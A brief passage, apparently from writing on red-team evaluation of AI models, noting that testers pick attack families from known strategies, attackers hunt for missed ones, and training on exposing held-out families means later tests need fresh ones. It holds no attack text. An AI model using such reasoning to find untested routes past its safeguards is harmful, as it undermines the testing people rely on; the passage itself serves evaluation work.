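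Testers choose attack families from strategies that somebody has already described, not at random, and attackers look for the ones that testers missed. Developers will also want to train on any held-out family that exposes a weakness, which is sensible, but the next test then needs new families.
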